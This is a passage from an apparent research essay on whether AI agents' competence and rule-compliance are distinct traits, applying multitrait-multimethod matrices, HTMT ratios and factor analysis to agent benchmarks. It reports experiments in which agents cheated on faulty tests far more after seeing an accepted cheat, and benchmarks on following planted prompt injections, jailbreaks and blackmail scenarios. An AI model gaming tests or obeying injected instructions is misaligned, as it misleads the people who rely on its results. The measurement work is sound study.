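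Compliance clearly changed in these experiments, but they cannot show that completion stayed the same. Passing the faulty test and breaking the rule were the same event, and Vaid did not separately score whether each agent could solve the underlying problem. The design assumes that the model's underlying ability was fixed because its weights did not change between conditions, but this is not a measured completion rate. Running each submission against a corrected set of tests would have provided one.

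The differences between models are again more useful evidence. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. It had evidently understood the problem, so its honesty is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill.

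The effect carried over to new work, at least for a while. When gpt-5.6-luna agents were given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if their first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A compliance rate therefore depends on what the agent has seen earlier in the run, and a benchmark that tests each agent alone could badly underestimate how often the same model breaks rules in a team.

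## Testing convergent and discriminant validity step by step

Changing an instruction shows what affects a particular agent's compliance. To test whether competence and compliance are separate traits, a researcher also has to correlate their scores across a panel of agents. A single correlation isn't enough, because method variance may account for part of it. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

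### A small invented matrix

Suppose a researcher tests a panel of agents in two environments. In a service simulation, the agents change bookings for simulated customers. In a terminal, they repair software by typing commands. Both environments have tasks with checkable results and rules to follow, such as getting an explicit yes before changing a booking, or leaving the test files alone. Each agent gets a competence score (C1) and a compliance score (F1) in the simulation, and another pair (C2 and F2) in the terminal. The correlations below are invented.

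| | C1 | F1 | C2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** (competence, simulation) | (0.90) | | | |
| **F1** (compliance, simulation) | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| **C2** (competence, terminal) | 0.75 | 0.52 | (0.92) | |
| **F2** (compliance, terminal) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a score agrees with a repeat of the same measurement. To estimate the reliability of C1, the researcher could split the simulation tasks into two random halves, score every agent on each half, correlate the two sets, and adjust for each half being shorter than the full test. The other numbers are correlations between different scores. The 0.70, for example, means that agents that completed more tasks in the simulation also tended to follow more of its rules.

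Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a matrix:

| What should hold | Invented figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same trait correlates well above zero across methods | 0.75 for competence, 0.60 for compliance | Pass |
| Those correlations exceed the ones between different traits measured by different methods | 0.50 and 0.52 | Pass |
| They also exceed the ones between different traits measured by the same method | 0.70 in the simulation, 0.55 in the terminal | Competence passes, compliance fails in the simulation |
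| The traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method | Only one correlation per method | Needs at least three traits |

Both traits therefore show convergent validity. But an agent's compliance in the simulation correlates more strongly with its competence there (0.70) than with its compliance in the terminal (0.60), which counts against discriminant validity.

Method variance is the likely cause. Campbell and Fiske detect it by checking whether two traits correlate more strongly when measured by the same method than by different methods. Competence and compliance correlate at about 0.51 when measured in different environments. The correlation is 0.19 higher within the simulation but only 0.04 higher within the terminal, so something about the simulation probably inflates it. For instance, runs that stall early might lose credit on both scores, as may happen on CXBench.

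Compliance scores agree less well across the two settings than competence scores do, so compliance could also differ somewhat between the settings. This would fit the MOSAIC results, in which models ranked differently on different rules.

Measures of human traits often fail the same comparison. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 traits. For every trait, the two groups' ratings agreed no more closely than ratings of different traits by the same group.

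An animal study they reprint is even closer to the invented example. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Anyone who had used only the wheel could easily have concluded that hunger and thirst were a single drive.

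### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error lowers correlations, so a noisy compliance score can look distinct from competence merely because it is noisy. If the compliance score had a reliability of only 0.40 and the competence score 0.90, two identical traits would correlate at just √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value the two reliabilities allow:

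corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

For competence and compliance in the simulation, this gives 0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.80.

| Pair of scores | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Competence across environments | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Compliance across environments | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Competence and compliance in the simulation | 0.70 | 0.80 |
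| Competence and compliance in the terminal | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Competence and compliance across environments | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.59 for both |

The correction doesn't rescue compliance, because 0.73 is still below 0.80. It also leaves competence with a lead of only 0.02 in the simulation.

The formula assumes that the random errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is doubtful when both come from the same runs. A chance misunderstanding with a simulated customer could lower both scores. The observed 0.70 would then already be too high, and the correction would raise it further. To avoid this, the researcher can score every run for both traits but correlate completion on the odd-numbered tasks with compliance on the even-numbered ones, then apply the correction using the reliabilities of those half-length scores.

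### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio and its cut-offs

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) condenses the comparison into one number. It divides the average correlation between different traits by the typical correlation between measures of the same trait, taken as a geometric mean:

HTMT = [(0.70 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.52) / 4] / √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.5675 / 0.671 ≈ 0.85

The result estimates how strongly the two traits correlate once random error is removed, and a value near 1 means the measures do not distinguish them. Unreliability lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio needs no separate correction.

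Researchers commonly require a value below 0.85 or, more leniently, below 0.90. The higher limit appears in *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*, a help page for the statistics program SmartPLS. The invented agents barely pass the stricter limit, at 0.846. They would have failed it if one of the cross-environment correlations had been 0.54 instead of 0.52.

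Neither cut-off marks an abrupt change in how much two traits overlap. Traits that correlate at 0.85 share 72% of their variance, and traits that correlate at 0.90 share 81%. *HTMT2*, which proposes an improved version of the ratio, also discusses an older test of whether the correlation differs from 1. With a large enough panel, two traits that correlate at 0.95 would pass that test but fail both cut-offs.

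The disagreement goes back to the origin of discriminant validity. Psychologists first presented it as a set of empirical criteria, according to *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022). The abstract of an earlier version, *Discriminant Validity*, adds that these criteria came without a clear definition that would apply outside the matrix, and that researchers introduced some later techniques ad hoc.

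For agents, a bigger problem is that the ratio averages all four correlations between competence and compliance, including the two measured within the same environment. The ratio was designed for questionnaires, where the "methods" are usually different questions, so it does not separate out method variance. Using only the two cross-environment correlations gives 0.51 / 0.671, or about 0.76, which is below both limits. Which correlations are averaged therefore matters more here than whether the limit is 0.85 or 0.90.

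It makes sense to publish both versions with their uncertainty, which can be estimated by bootstrapping. This means drawing agents from the panel at random with replacement, recomputing the ratio, and repeating the process thousands of times. SmartPLS recommends this for testing whether a value is significantly below the limit. With a panel of a few dozen agents, the range would probably be wide enough to include both cut-offs.

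### What latent-variable models add

Latent-variable models estimate an unobserved trait from several indicators. In the simulation, the researcher could divide the tasks into three sets and use the completion rate on each set as an indicator of C1. The model attributes the variation the three rates share to a factor and treats the rest as error. If the researcher sets up F1, C2 and F2 the same way, the model can estimate the correlations between the four factors.

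Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) build Campbell and Fiske's matrix this way in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They first check whether the indicators of each factor belong together, which a simple correction for unreliability assumes. They then test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons using a standard error for each difference between correlations.

They demonstrated it on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, measuring five traits, such as motivation and achievement, in each of five school subjects. Students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with confidence in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 had a standard error of 0.015, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all traits and subjects, however, the average correlation for the same trait in different subjects was only 0.04 higher than the average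 for different traits in the same subject.

A latent correlation still contains method variance. If the simulated customer makes competence and compliance scores rise or fall together on every set of tasks, the estimated factors will include that effect. For the invented agents, the latent correlation would be close to the 0.80 from the simpler correction.

A more complex model splits each score into a trait part, a method part and error so that method variance can be removed. It often fails to converge, meaning that the software cannot find a stable set of estimates, or it produces impossible values such as negative variances. Marsh and colleagues note that this happens even with data simulated specifically to fit the model. The invented matrix is too small for this model in any case. It has only six correlations, while the model has ten unknowns: four trait loadings, four method loadings,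 a correlation between the traits and another between the methods, so many different solutions would fit equally well.

Researchers can make the model easier to fit by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated or by leaving out one of the method factors, but experts don't agree on which version to use. Assuming uncorrelated methods would be risky when two environments share a harness or a judge model. The approach of Marsh and colleagues rarely has convergence problems because it fits only the measurement model. It needs at least two traits and two methods, preferably with three or more indicators for each combination. Marsh and colleagues also suggest more than 200 test-takers, which is a large number when the test-takers are agents.

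They also use the matrix to divide up the differences between test-takers. The same arithmetic works on the corrected correlations of the invented agents:

| Source of differences | Calculation | Invented agents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level, shared by all scores | Different traits, different methods | 59% | 15% |
| Particular trait | Same trait across methods, minus the general level | 19% | 28% |
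| Particular method (for the students, school subject) | Different traits within a method, minus the general level | 13% | 24% |
| Particular combination of trait and method | Remainder | 9% | 33% |

Among the invented agents, a general level accounts for 59% of the reliable differences, but about a fifth still depends on whether the score measures competence or compliance. A strong general ability and a partly separate compliance trait can therefore coexist. The 59% may overstate the role of general ability, though, because it includes the effect of anything the two environments share, such as a harness.

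### What counts as a method for an agent

The environment is the obvious method to vary, but changing it usually changes other things too. For example, the simulation might use a judge model while the terminal uses a program to check the logs. The judge could then be responsible for the high correlation of 0.70. A researcher can test this by having people rescore the same simulation runs. If the correlation falls to about 0.55, the judge was probably the cause. If it stays near 0.70, the next step is to rerun the tasks with a different harness or simulated customer.

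Whether the harness is a method depends on what the researcher wants to compare. A company choosing between finished agents buys the model and harness together, so the harness is part of what it tests. A researcher comparing the underlying models should treat the harness as a method and run each model in several harnesses. Otherwise, they could mistake differences between harnesses for differences between models. The differences between harnesses were large in the experiments that put agents under pressure.

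Scorers and prompt wordings can be methods too, but some changes are too small to test validity. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two judge models with the same instructions, or between two paraphrases of a rule, is closer to reliability. A person reading transcripts and a program checking tool logs differ much more, so their agreement is better evidence of validity. Rewording a rule can also change what it requires. "Ask before changing a booking" and "Try to ask before changing a booking" are different rules, so a difference in compliance between them would not be method variance.

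If two methods are not fully independent, all the correlations between them may rise, including those between different traits. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise looking at how much higher the correlations are for the same trait than for different traits. For the invented compliance scores, that margin is only about 0.09 (0.60 against 0.51), so the evidence is much weaker than it would seem from the 0.60 alone.

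Researchers can even swap the traits and the methods. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the data on the "social intelligence" test so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary were the traits, and social and abstract content were the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, although social intelligence had shown none. Similarly, a researcher who wanted to measure general customer service skill could treat the simulation's 0.70 as agreement between two measures of that skill.

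### Two applications to language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models but tests no models and reports no correlations of its own. The framework treats a model's answers as points in a space and defines nine measures of distance or spread, such as how far the answers move when the question is paraphrased. It assigns these measures to three traits, called instability, position and coverage, and treats paraphrasing, translation and assigned personas as methods.

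The cells of the resulting table contain different formulas instead of correlations between comparable scores, so it is not a matrix in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The claim that the three traits are orthogonal, or independent, is also untested. The only relevant correlation they quote comes from another team's work. It is −0.41, between political slant and coverage of opposing viewpoints, and does little to support independence.

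The framework would be hard to apply to competence and compliance anyway, because Sakhawat and colleagues exclude logic, arithmetic and executable code, where changing one character can change the result completely. This rules out most terminal work, and the same objection applies to a booking database, where one wrong digit can put a customer on the wrong flight.

One of their ideas worth borrowing is to divide the shift caused by a prompt change by the model's ordinary variation. Suppose a new harness lowers an agent's compliance rate by 10 points. If the rate typically varies by 2 points when the researcher repeats the whole benchmark, the harness has a large effect. If it varies by 10, the drop could easily be chance.

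In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and found five factors, including deference, guardedness and verbosity. The table he labels a multitrait-multimethod matrix correlates these factors with the models' scores on a human personality test. The largest correlation was 0.53 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The table can suggest that the traits are distinct. It cannot establish convergent validity, because that requires correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods, and the two questionnaires measure different traits by much the same method, a rating on a five-point scale.

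Other results in the study come closer to a proper test:

| Two ways of measuring the same traits | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct questions and multiple-choice scenarios | −0.07 |
| Self-report and human ratings of behaviour | 0.09 |
| Human ratings and judge models' ratings | 0.51 |

The self-reports fail the most basic of Campbell and Fiske's criteria because they barely agree with any other measure. Yet the questionnaire was very reliable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated administrations. An agent benchmark could have the same fault, producing nearly identical compliance rates every time without measuring compliance.

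The study also shows the limits of correcting for unreliability. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, or 0.71 after correction. But the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Scaling that interval by the same factor would put its upper end above 1, the highest possible correlation. When ratings are this unreliable, collecting more of them is more useful than correcting the correlation.

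At least one of the methods in a matrix should use a program or a human reader, because two compliance measures that both rely on language models might agree only through biases the models share. This concern comes from Contreras's results on responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with a user), where the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from judge models but only 0.18 with human ratings. This was a single comparison and only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. He measured neither task completion nor obedience to stated rules, so his results cannot show whether competence and compliance are separate.

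## What correlations between agent benchmarks have shown

Probably the closest published test of competence against compliance across a panel of models is an audit of safety benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025:

| Benchmark | What the model does | What raises its safety score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels records of past agent runs as safe or unsafe | Correct labels |
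| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains planted instructions | Not following those instructions |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks that take several steps | Completing less of each task |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated chat workspace with planted instructions | Stopping short of the attacker's goal |

They also gave the models two knowledge tests, MMLU (general multiple-choice questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and averaged the standardized scores. They used three outside measures: success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how safely it handled forbidden requests inside three jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

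### Taking out what knowledge explains

A safety score might correlate with task success only because more knowledgeable models do better on both. A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the part that a third variable explains. For scores *x* and *y* and a third variable *z*, the usual formula is

*r*(*xy* given *z*) = (*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²))

If compliance and completion correlate at 0.50 across a panel, and each correlates at 0.70 with knowledge, their partial correlation controlling for knowledge is (0.50 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. Knowledge therefore accounts for nearly all of the original 0.50. Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version, in which they predicted each model's rank on both measures from its knowledge rank, then correlated the prediction errors.

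The top row below shows plain correlations with knowledge, and the others are partial correlations. Each rests on 19 to 21 models.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (safe records recognized) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

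No safety score had a detectable association with task success beyond what knowledge explained. Wang and colleagues say this result does not establish discriminant validity, and the panel was too small to do so. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. It would miss a true correlation of 0.40 about two times in three. For AgentHarm and task success, the 95% interval runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

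A larger panel would not entirely fix this, because a partial correlation alone can't show whether competence and compliance are distinct. It would be near zero if completion and compliance were unrelated, but also if one general ability drove both, as in the invented example. The plain correlation would be high only in the second case, so a researcher needs it too.

The table's top row is more useful here. Across the 20 models with both measures, knowledge correlated at +0.60 with task success but at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference is about 1.0, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so a single ability that raises every score would explain these results poorly. The negative correlation may not hold for other models, however. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, it weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. They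 did not rerun the τ²-bench tasks on the new models, so we don't know whether the contrast would hold for them.

The correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is the best evidence of convergence in the audit. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but AgentHarm uses multi-step tool tasks and the jailbreak test uses single prompts. Resampling whole developers instead of individual models gives a wide interval, from +0.17 to +0.97. The correlation also depends on how two models with no valid AgentHarm result would have scored. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, it would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero. Both tests also use judge models from OpenAI, although the jailbreak scores barely changed with a judge from Google.

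### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, the audit found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm safety scores. Earlier in the audit, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and models that were good at recognizing safe records tended to complete more of the harmful tasks.

Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce with seven models and two unrelated scores. Similarly, the correlation between R-Judge and MMLU fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The nearly opposite rankings on MOSAIC's two paragraph rules also come from only seven models, so they may also be due to chance.

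Even 18 models is a small sample, partly because they come from just eight developers. Removing one developer at a time moved the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Models from one developer often share training methods, so three more from the same company would probably add less information than three from different companies.

### Answering "unsafe" every time

R-Judge's headline score is F1, here the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of its 571 records, 301 are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

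F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

According to the published rates, o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled only 4% of the safe records but essentially all of the unsafe ones, which works out to an F1 of about 0.70. The two F1 scores are nearly equal even though o3-mini rarely labels a safe record unsafe and Llama labels almost every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama and 0.50 for the constant answer.

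How closely R-Judge appears to track competence also depends on the scoring formula. For the same answers from 20 models, its correlation with MMLU is +0.76 using F1, +0.71 using balanced accuracy and +0.16 using only the safe records. A researcher could therefore use the same data to conclude either that judging safety is mostly general ability or that the two are hardly related.

### From safety to ordinary rules

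Refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions can both count as compliance, but these benchmarks do not test ordinary rule-following, such as getting an explicit yes before changing a booking. An agent might refuse every harmful task and still forget the confirmation rule in a long conversation. R-Judge is even further from testing ordinary rule-following, because the model labels other agents' runs rather than following rules itself.

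An agent can also score as safe on AgentHarm by being incompetent. The safety score is 1 minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completed, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused often or been bad at the tasks. Counting failure as safety would lower the correlation between AgentHarm and task success, because weak agents fail at both harmful and harmless work. The correlation with jailbreak resistance seems less affected. It fell only from +0.72 to +0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the safety score with the refusal rate.

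InjecAgent has a related fault. Its usual score leaves out runs with invalid output, and the share of valid runs ranged from 39% to 100%. More knowledgeable models tended to produce more valid runs (a correlation of +0.55), so the score excludes more runs from less knowledgeable models. The score's partial correlation with task success is +0.09 if every invalid run is counted as safe and +0.30 if every one is counted as a successful attack.

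The correlations are about refusal and resistance to attack, so the main thing a study of compliance can reuse is the method, including the matched panel, the constant-answer baseline and the check on small samples.

### Four safety benchmarks with almost no agreement

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios that pressure agents to break ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target. They measured how well the four benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they don't agree at all. For the 11 models with complete results, *W* was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, and would score at least 0.10 94% of the time.

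Li and colleagues take this as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety, but the small differences between the models' scores may explain part of it. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models had an attack success rate of zero and the other had 2%, so there was almost no ranking to compare with other benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick, the one model with a high rate (42%), was missing from the calculation because its AgentHarm run had failed. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models completed between 4% and 20% of 50 harmful tasks, with each task worth two percentage points.

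GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions 100% of the time on AgentDojo but never on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues explain the 100% rates by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. That is possible, but an accidentally reversed scale would produce the same pattern. If the scale was reversed, correcting it would change the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the strongest in the study, from −0.53 to +0.53. Reading a few transcripts would show which explanation is right.

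The rankings from AgentDojo's four main workspaces, including banking and travel, correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.92. A reversed scale would affect every workspace equally, so these correlations don't rule one out. The workspaces also share a harness and a scorer, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity.

### Math, coding and reasoning rise together

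Scores on competence benchmarks correlate much more strongly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted 15 benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

These results narrowly pass a discriminant test. Models that do well on one math benchmark are only slightly more likely to do well on another math benchmark than on a coding benchmark. Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 gives 0.86, which is roughly equivalent to a heterotrait-monotrait ratio and falls between the two usual cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90. Epoch treats the agreement as support for a single capability scale. Factor models of such scores can test that claim more directly.

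But Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks spanning many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One benchmark in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly every test would rank those two in the same order. These gaps in release date raise correlations both within and between categories, which makes the categories look less distinct than they might among current models. Some of the correlations may also rest on very few models, since Epoch required two benchmarks to share only five. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant on a two-sided test.

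None of Epoch's categories measures compliance, so its figures cannot show whether models would rank similarly on rule-following. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. It adapts Campbell and Fiske's criteria to compare correlations between benchmarks that share a label with correlations between benchmarks that don't. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as those with the same label, while safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. One measure of bias, the accuracy score on the benchmark BBQ, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

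Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with a shared format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks with a shared concept. Some of this method variance could come from format gates, since their prompts for exact-match scoring included instructions such as "Respond only with a number". But all of the tests were single questions and answers, so these effects could be much larger or smaller for agents.

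### When general and agent benchmarks seem unrelated

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, report almost the opposite of Epoch's result. They found mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school math problems, and agent benchmarks for software repair, terminal work and customer service. Taken at face value, this would mean that a buyer could not judge a model's competence as an agent from its competence on ordinary questions.

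Each of these correlations is based on at most 12 models, and on fewer where a score was missing. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant. Developers reported the scores themselves, so the test conditions may have varied. The general scores are also for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools, while the agent scores are for the finished versions. Differences in that later training could easily hide a relationship between the two sets of scores.

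The models were also very similar on the general tests. Six of them scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on the software benchmark. Narrowing the range of one score lowers its correlation with another, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the full-range correlation is *r* and the spread shrinks to a fraction *k* of its original size, the new correlation is roughly

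*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

A correlation of 0.60 would fall to about 0.22 if the spread shrank to 30% of its original size. With a dozen models, the measured correlation could quite often be negative even if the true correlation were 0.22.

The audit by Wang and colleagues is a useful comparison because it also used retail tasks from τ²-bench. They tested 20 models, from small to fairly strong, using the same version of each throughout, and found a correlation of +0.60 between knowledge and task success. This seems a better estimate for a broad panel than the negative figures from Qin and colleagues, which are more relevant to choosing among a few similar models. Epoch's caveat about release dates concerns the same effect of model range, but in the opposite direction.

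*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, falls in between. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.44 to 0.67 with those of three general benchmarks. Its spatial planning tasks correlated at 0.895 with the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, across 12 models. The more similar tasks correlated more strongly, as a discriminant test would require, but they were a matched pair and the panel of models was again small.

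### How far the harness limits a correlation

Low agreement between agent benchmarks can also come from the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from the leaderboard that Kapoor's team built. It estimated how consistently each benchmark would rank models, and fixed combinations of model and harness, under different conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the fixed combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The models' reliability was lower because some models do much better in one harness than in another.

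Two benchmarks that run in unrelated harnesses and each rank models with a reliability of 0.40 would correlate at only 0.40, even if they measured the same trait.

The usual split-half check does not detect this problem. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the main benchmarks had split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96, but both halves came from the same run of the same model in the same harness. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 if the number of harnesses stayed the same. A low correlation between two agent benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure different traits in the models, unless each model has run in several harnesses.

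## Factor analyses that find one general ability

Ten benchmarks have 45 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis reduces these correlations to a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them. If one factor were enough, competence and compliance scores would rise and fall together because both depended on that factor. Several studies have found one dominant factor in language model benchmark scores, but few of them included a test of instruction following.

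### From a correlation table to loadings

Take three invented benchmarks for coding, science and customer service. Across a panel of models, coding correlates at 0.72 with science and at 0.63 with service, and science correlates at 0.56 with service. The simplest factor model treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test:

score on test *i* = *λᵢf* + *eᵢ*

Here *f* is a model's standing on the factor, and *λᵢ* is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on the factor. *eᵢ* covers everything else, including random error and skills specific to that test. If scores are standardized and the *eᵢ* terms are unrelated to each other and to the factor, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, *λᵢλⱼ*.

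This lets a researcher work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. The squared loading for coding is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for science and 0.7 for service. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%. The rest is the test's uniqueness.

Three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so fitting three benchmarks barely tests the model. A fourth benchmark provides a real test because it adds three correlations but only one loading. Suppose the fourth is another service test with a loading of 0.6. The model predicts that the two service tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they actually correlate at 0.60, they share something that the factor misses. The researcher can then add a second factor or a residual correlation, which directly links the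 parts of the two scores that the factor doesn't explain.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the general form **x** = **Lf** + **e**, where **L** is a table of loadings with one row per test and one column per factor.

Principal component analysis looks similar, and researchers often use it for the same purpose. It builds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the total variance as possible, including noise and anything specific to one test. Kearns points out that this amounts to setting **e** to zero. In the invented example, the first component captures 76% of the variance and the single factor explains 65%, although both come from the same three correlations. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

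### Choosing the number of factors

Chance alone produces some correlations, so a second factor always explains some of the variance. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide whether it explains enough to keep. They compute each component's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it captures when every benchmark contributes 1. They then shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models to destroy any real correlations and recompute the eigenvalues. They repeat this thousands of times and keep only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data.

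Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this to 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, math, science and coding. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, or 90% of the variance. With shuffled data, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 only 5% of the time. The second eigenvalue was 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so Krakauer kept one component.

However, a second component could not have passed this test even if it were real, because the first accounted for 4.50 of the 5 units of variance and left at most 0.50 for the second. When one factor dominates, parallel analysis is good evidence for that factor but weak evidence against a smaller one.

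### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. The factor model fitted poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models.

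None of the tasks tested instruction following, but eight of the 29 models had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in responding to instructions and questions. Those models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of +0.44) and lower on language modeling (−0.50). Five of the eight came from OpenAI, so these correlations could partly reflect that company's methods.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger panel. According to Kearns, they cut 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591, largely by removing redundant ones. They tried to sort the benchmarks into categories from a theory of human abilities but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that loaded on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

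### 156 models on ten benchmarks

The most useful analysis for comparing competence with compliance is in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which mainly adapts tests of human cognition for language models. To show that existing benchmarks overlap, the paper also analyzes published scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The ten include two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, and one test of instruction following, IFBench, which comes from the work by Pyatkin's team on 58 new constraints.

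Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The last column below is 1 minus the squared loading.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 11% |
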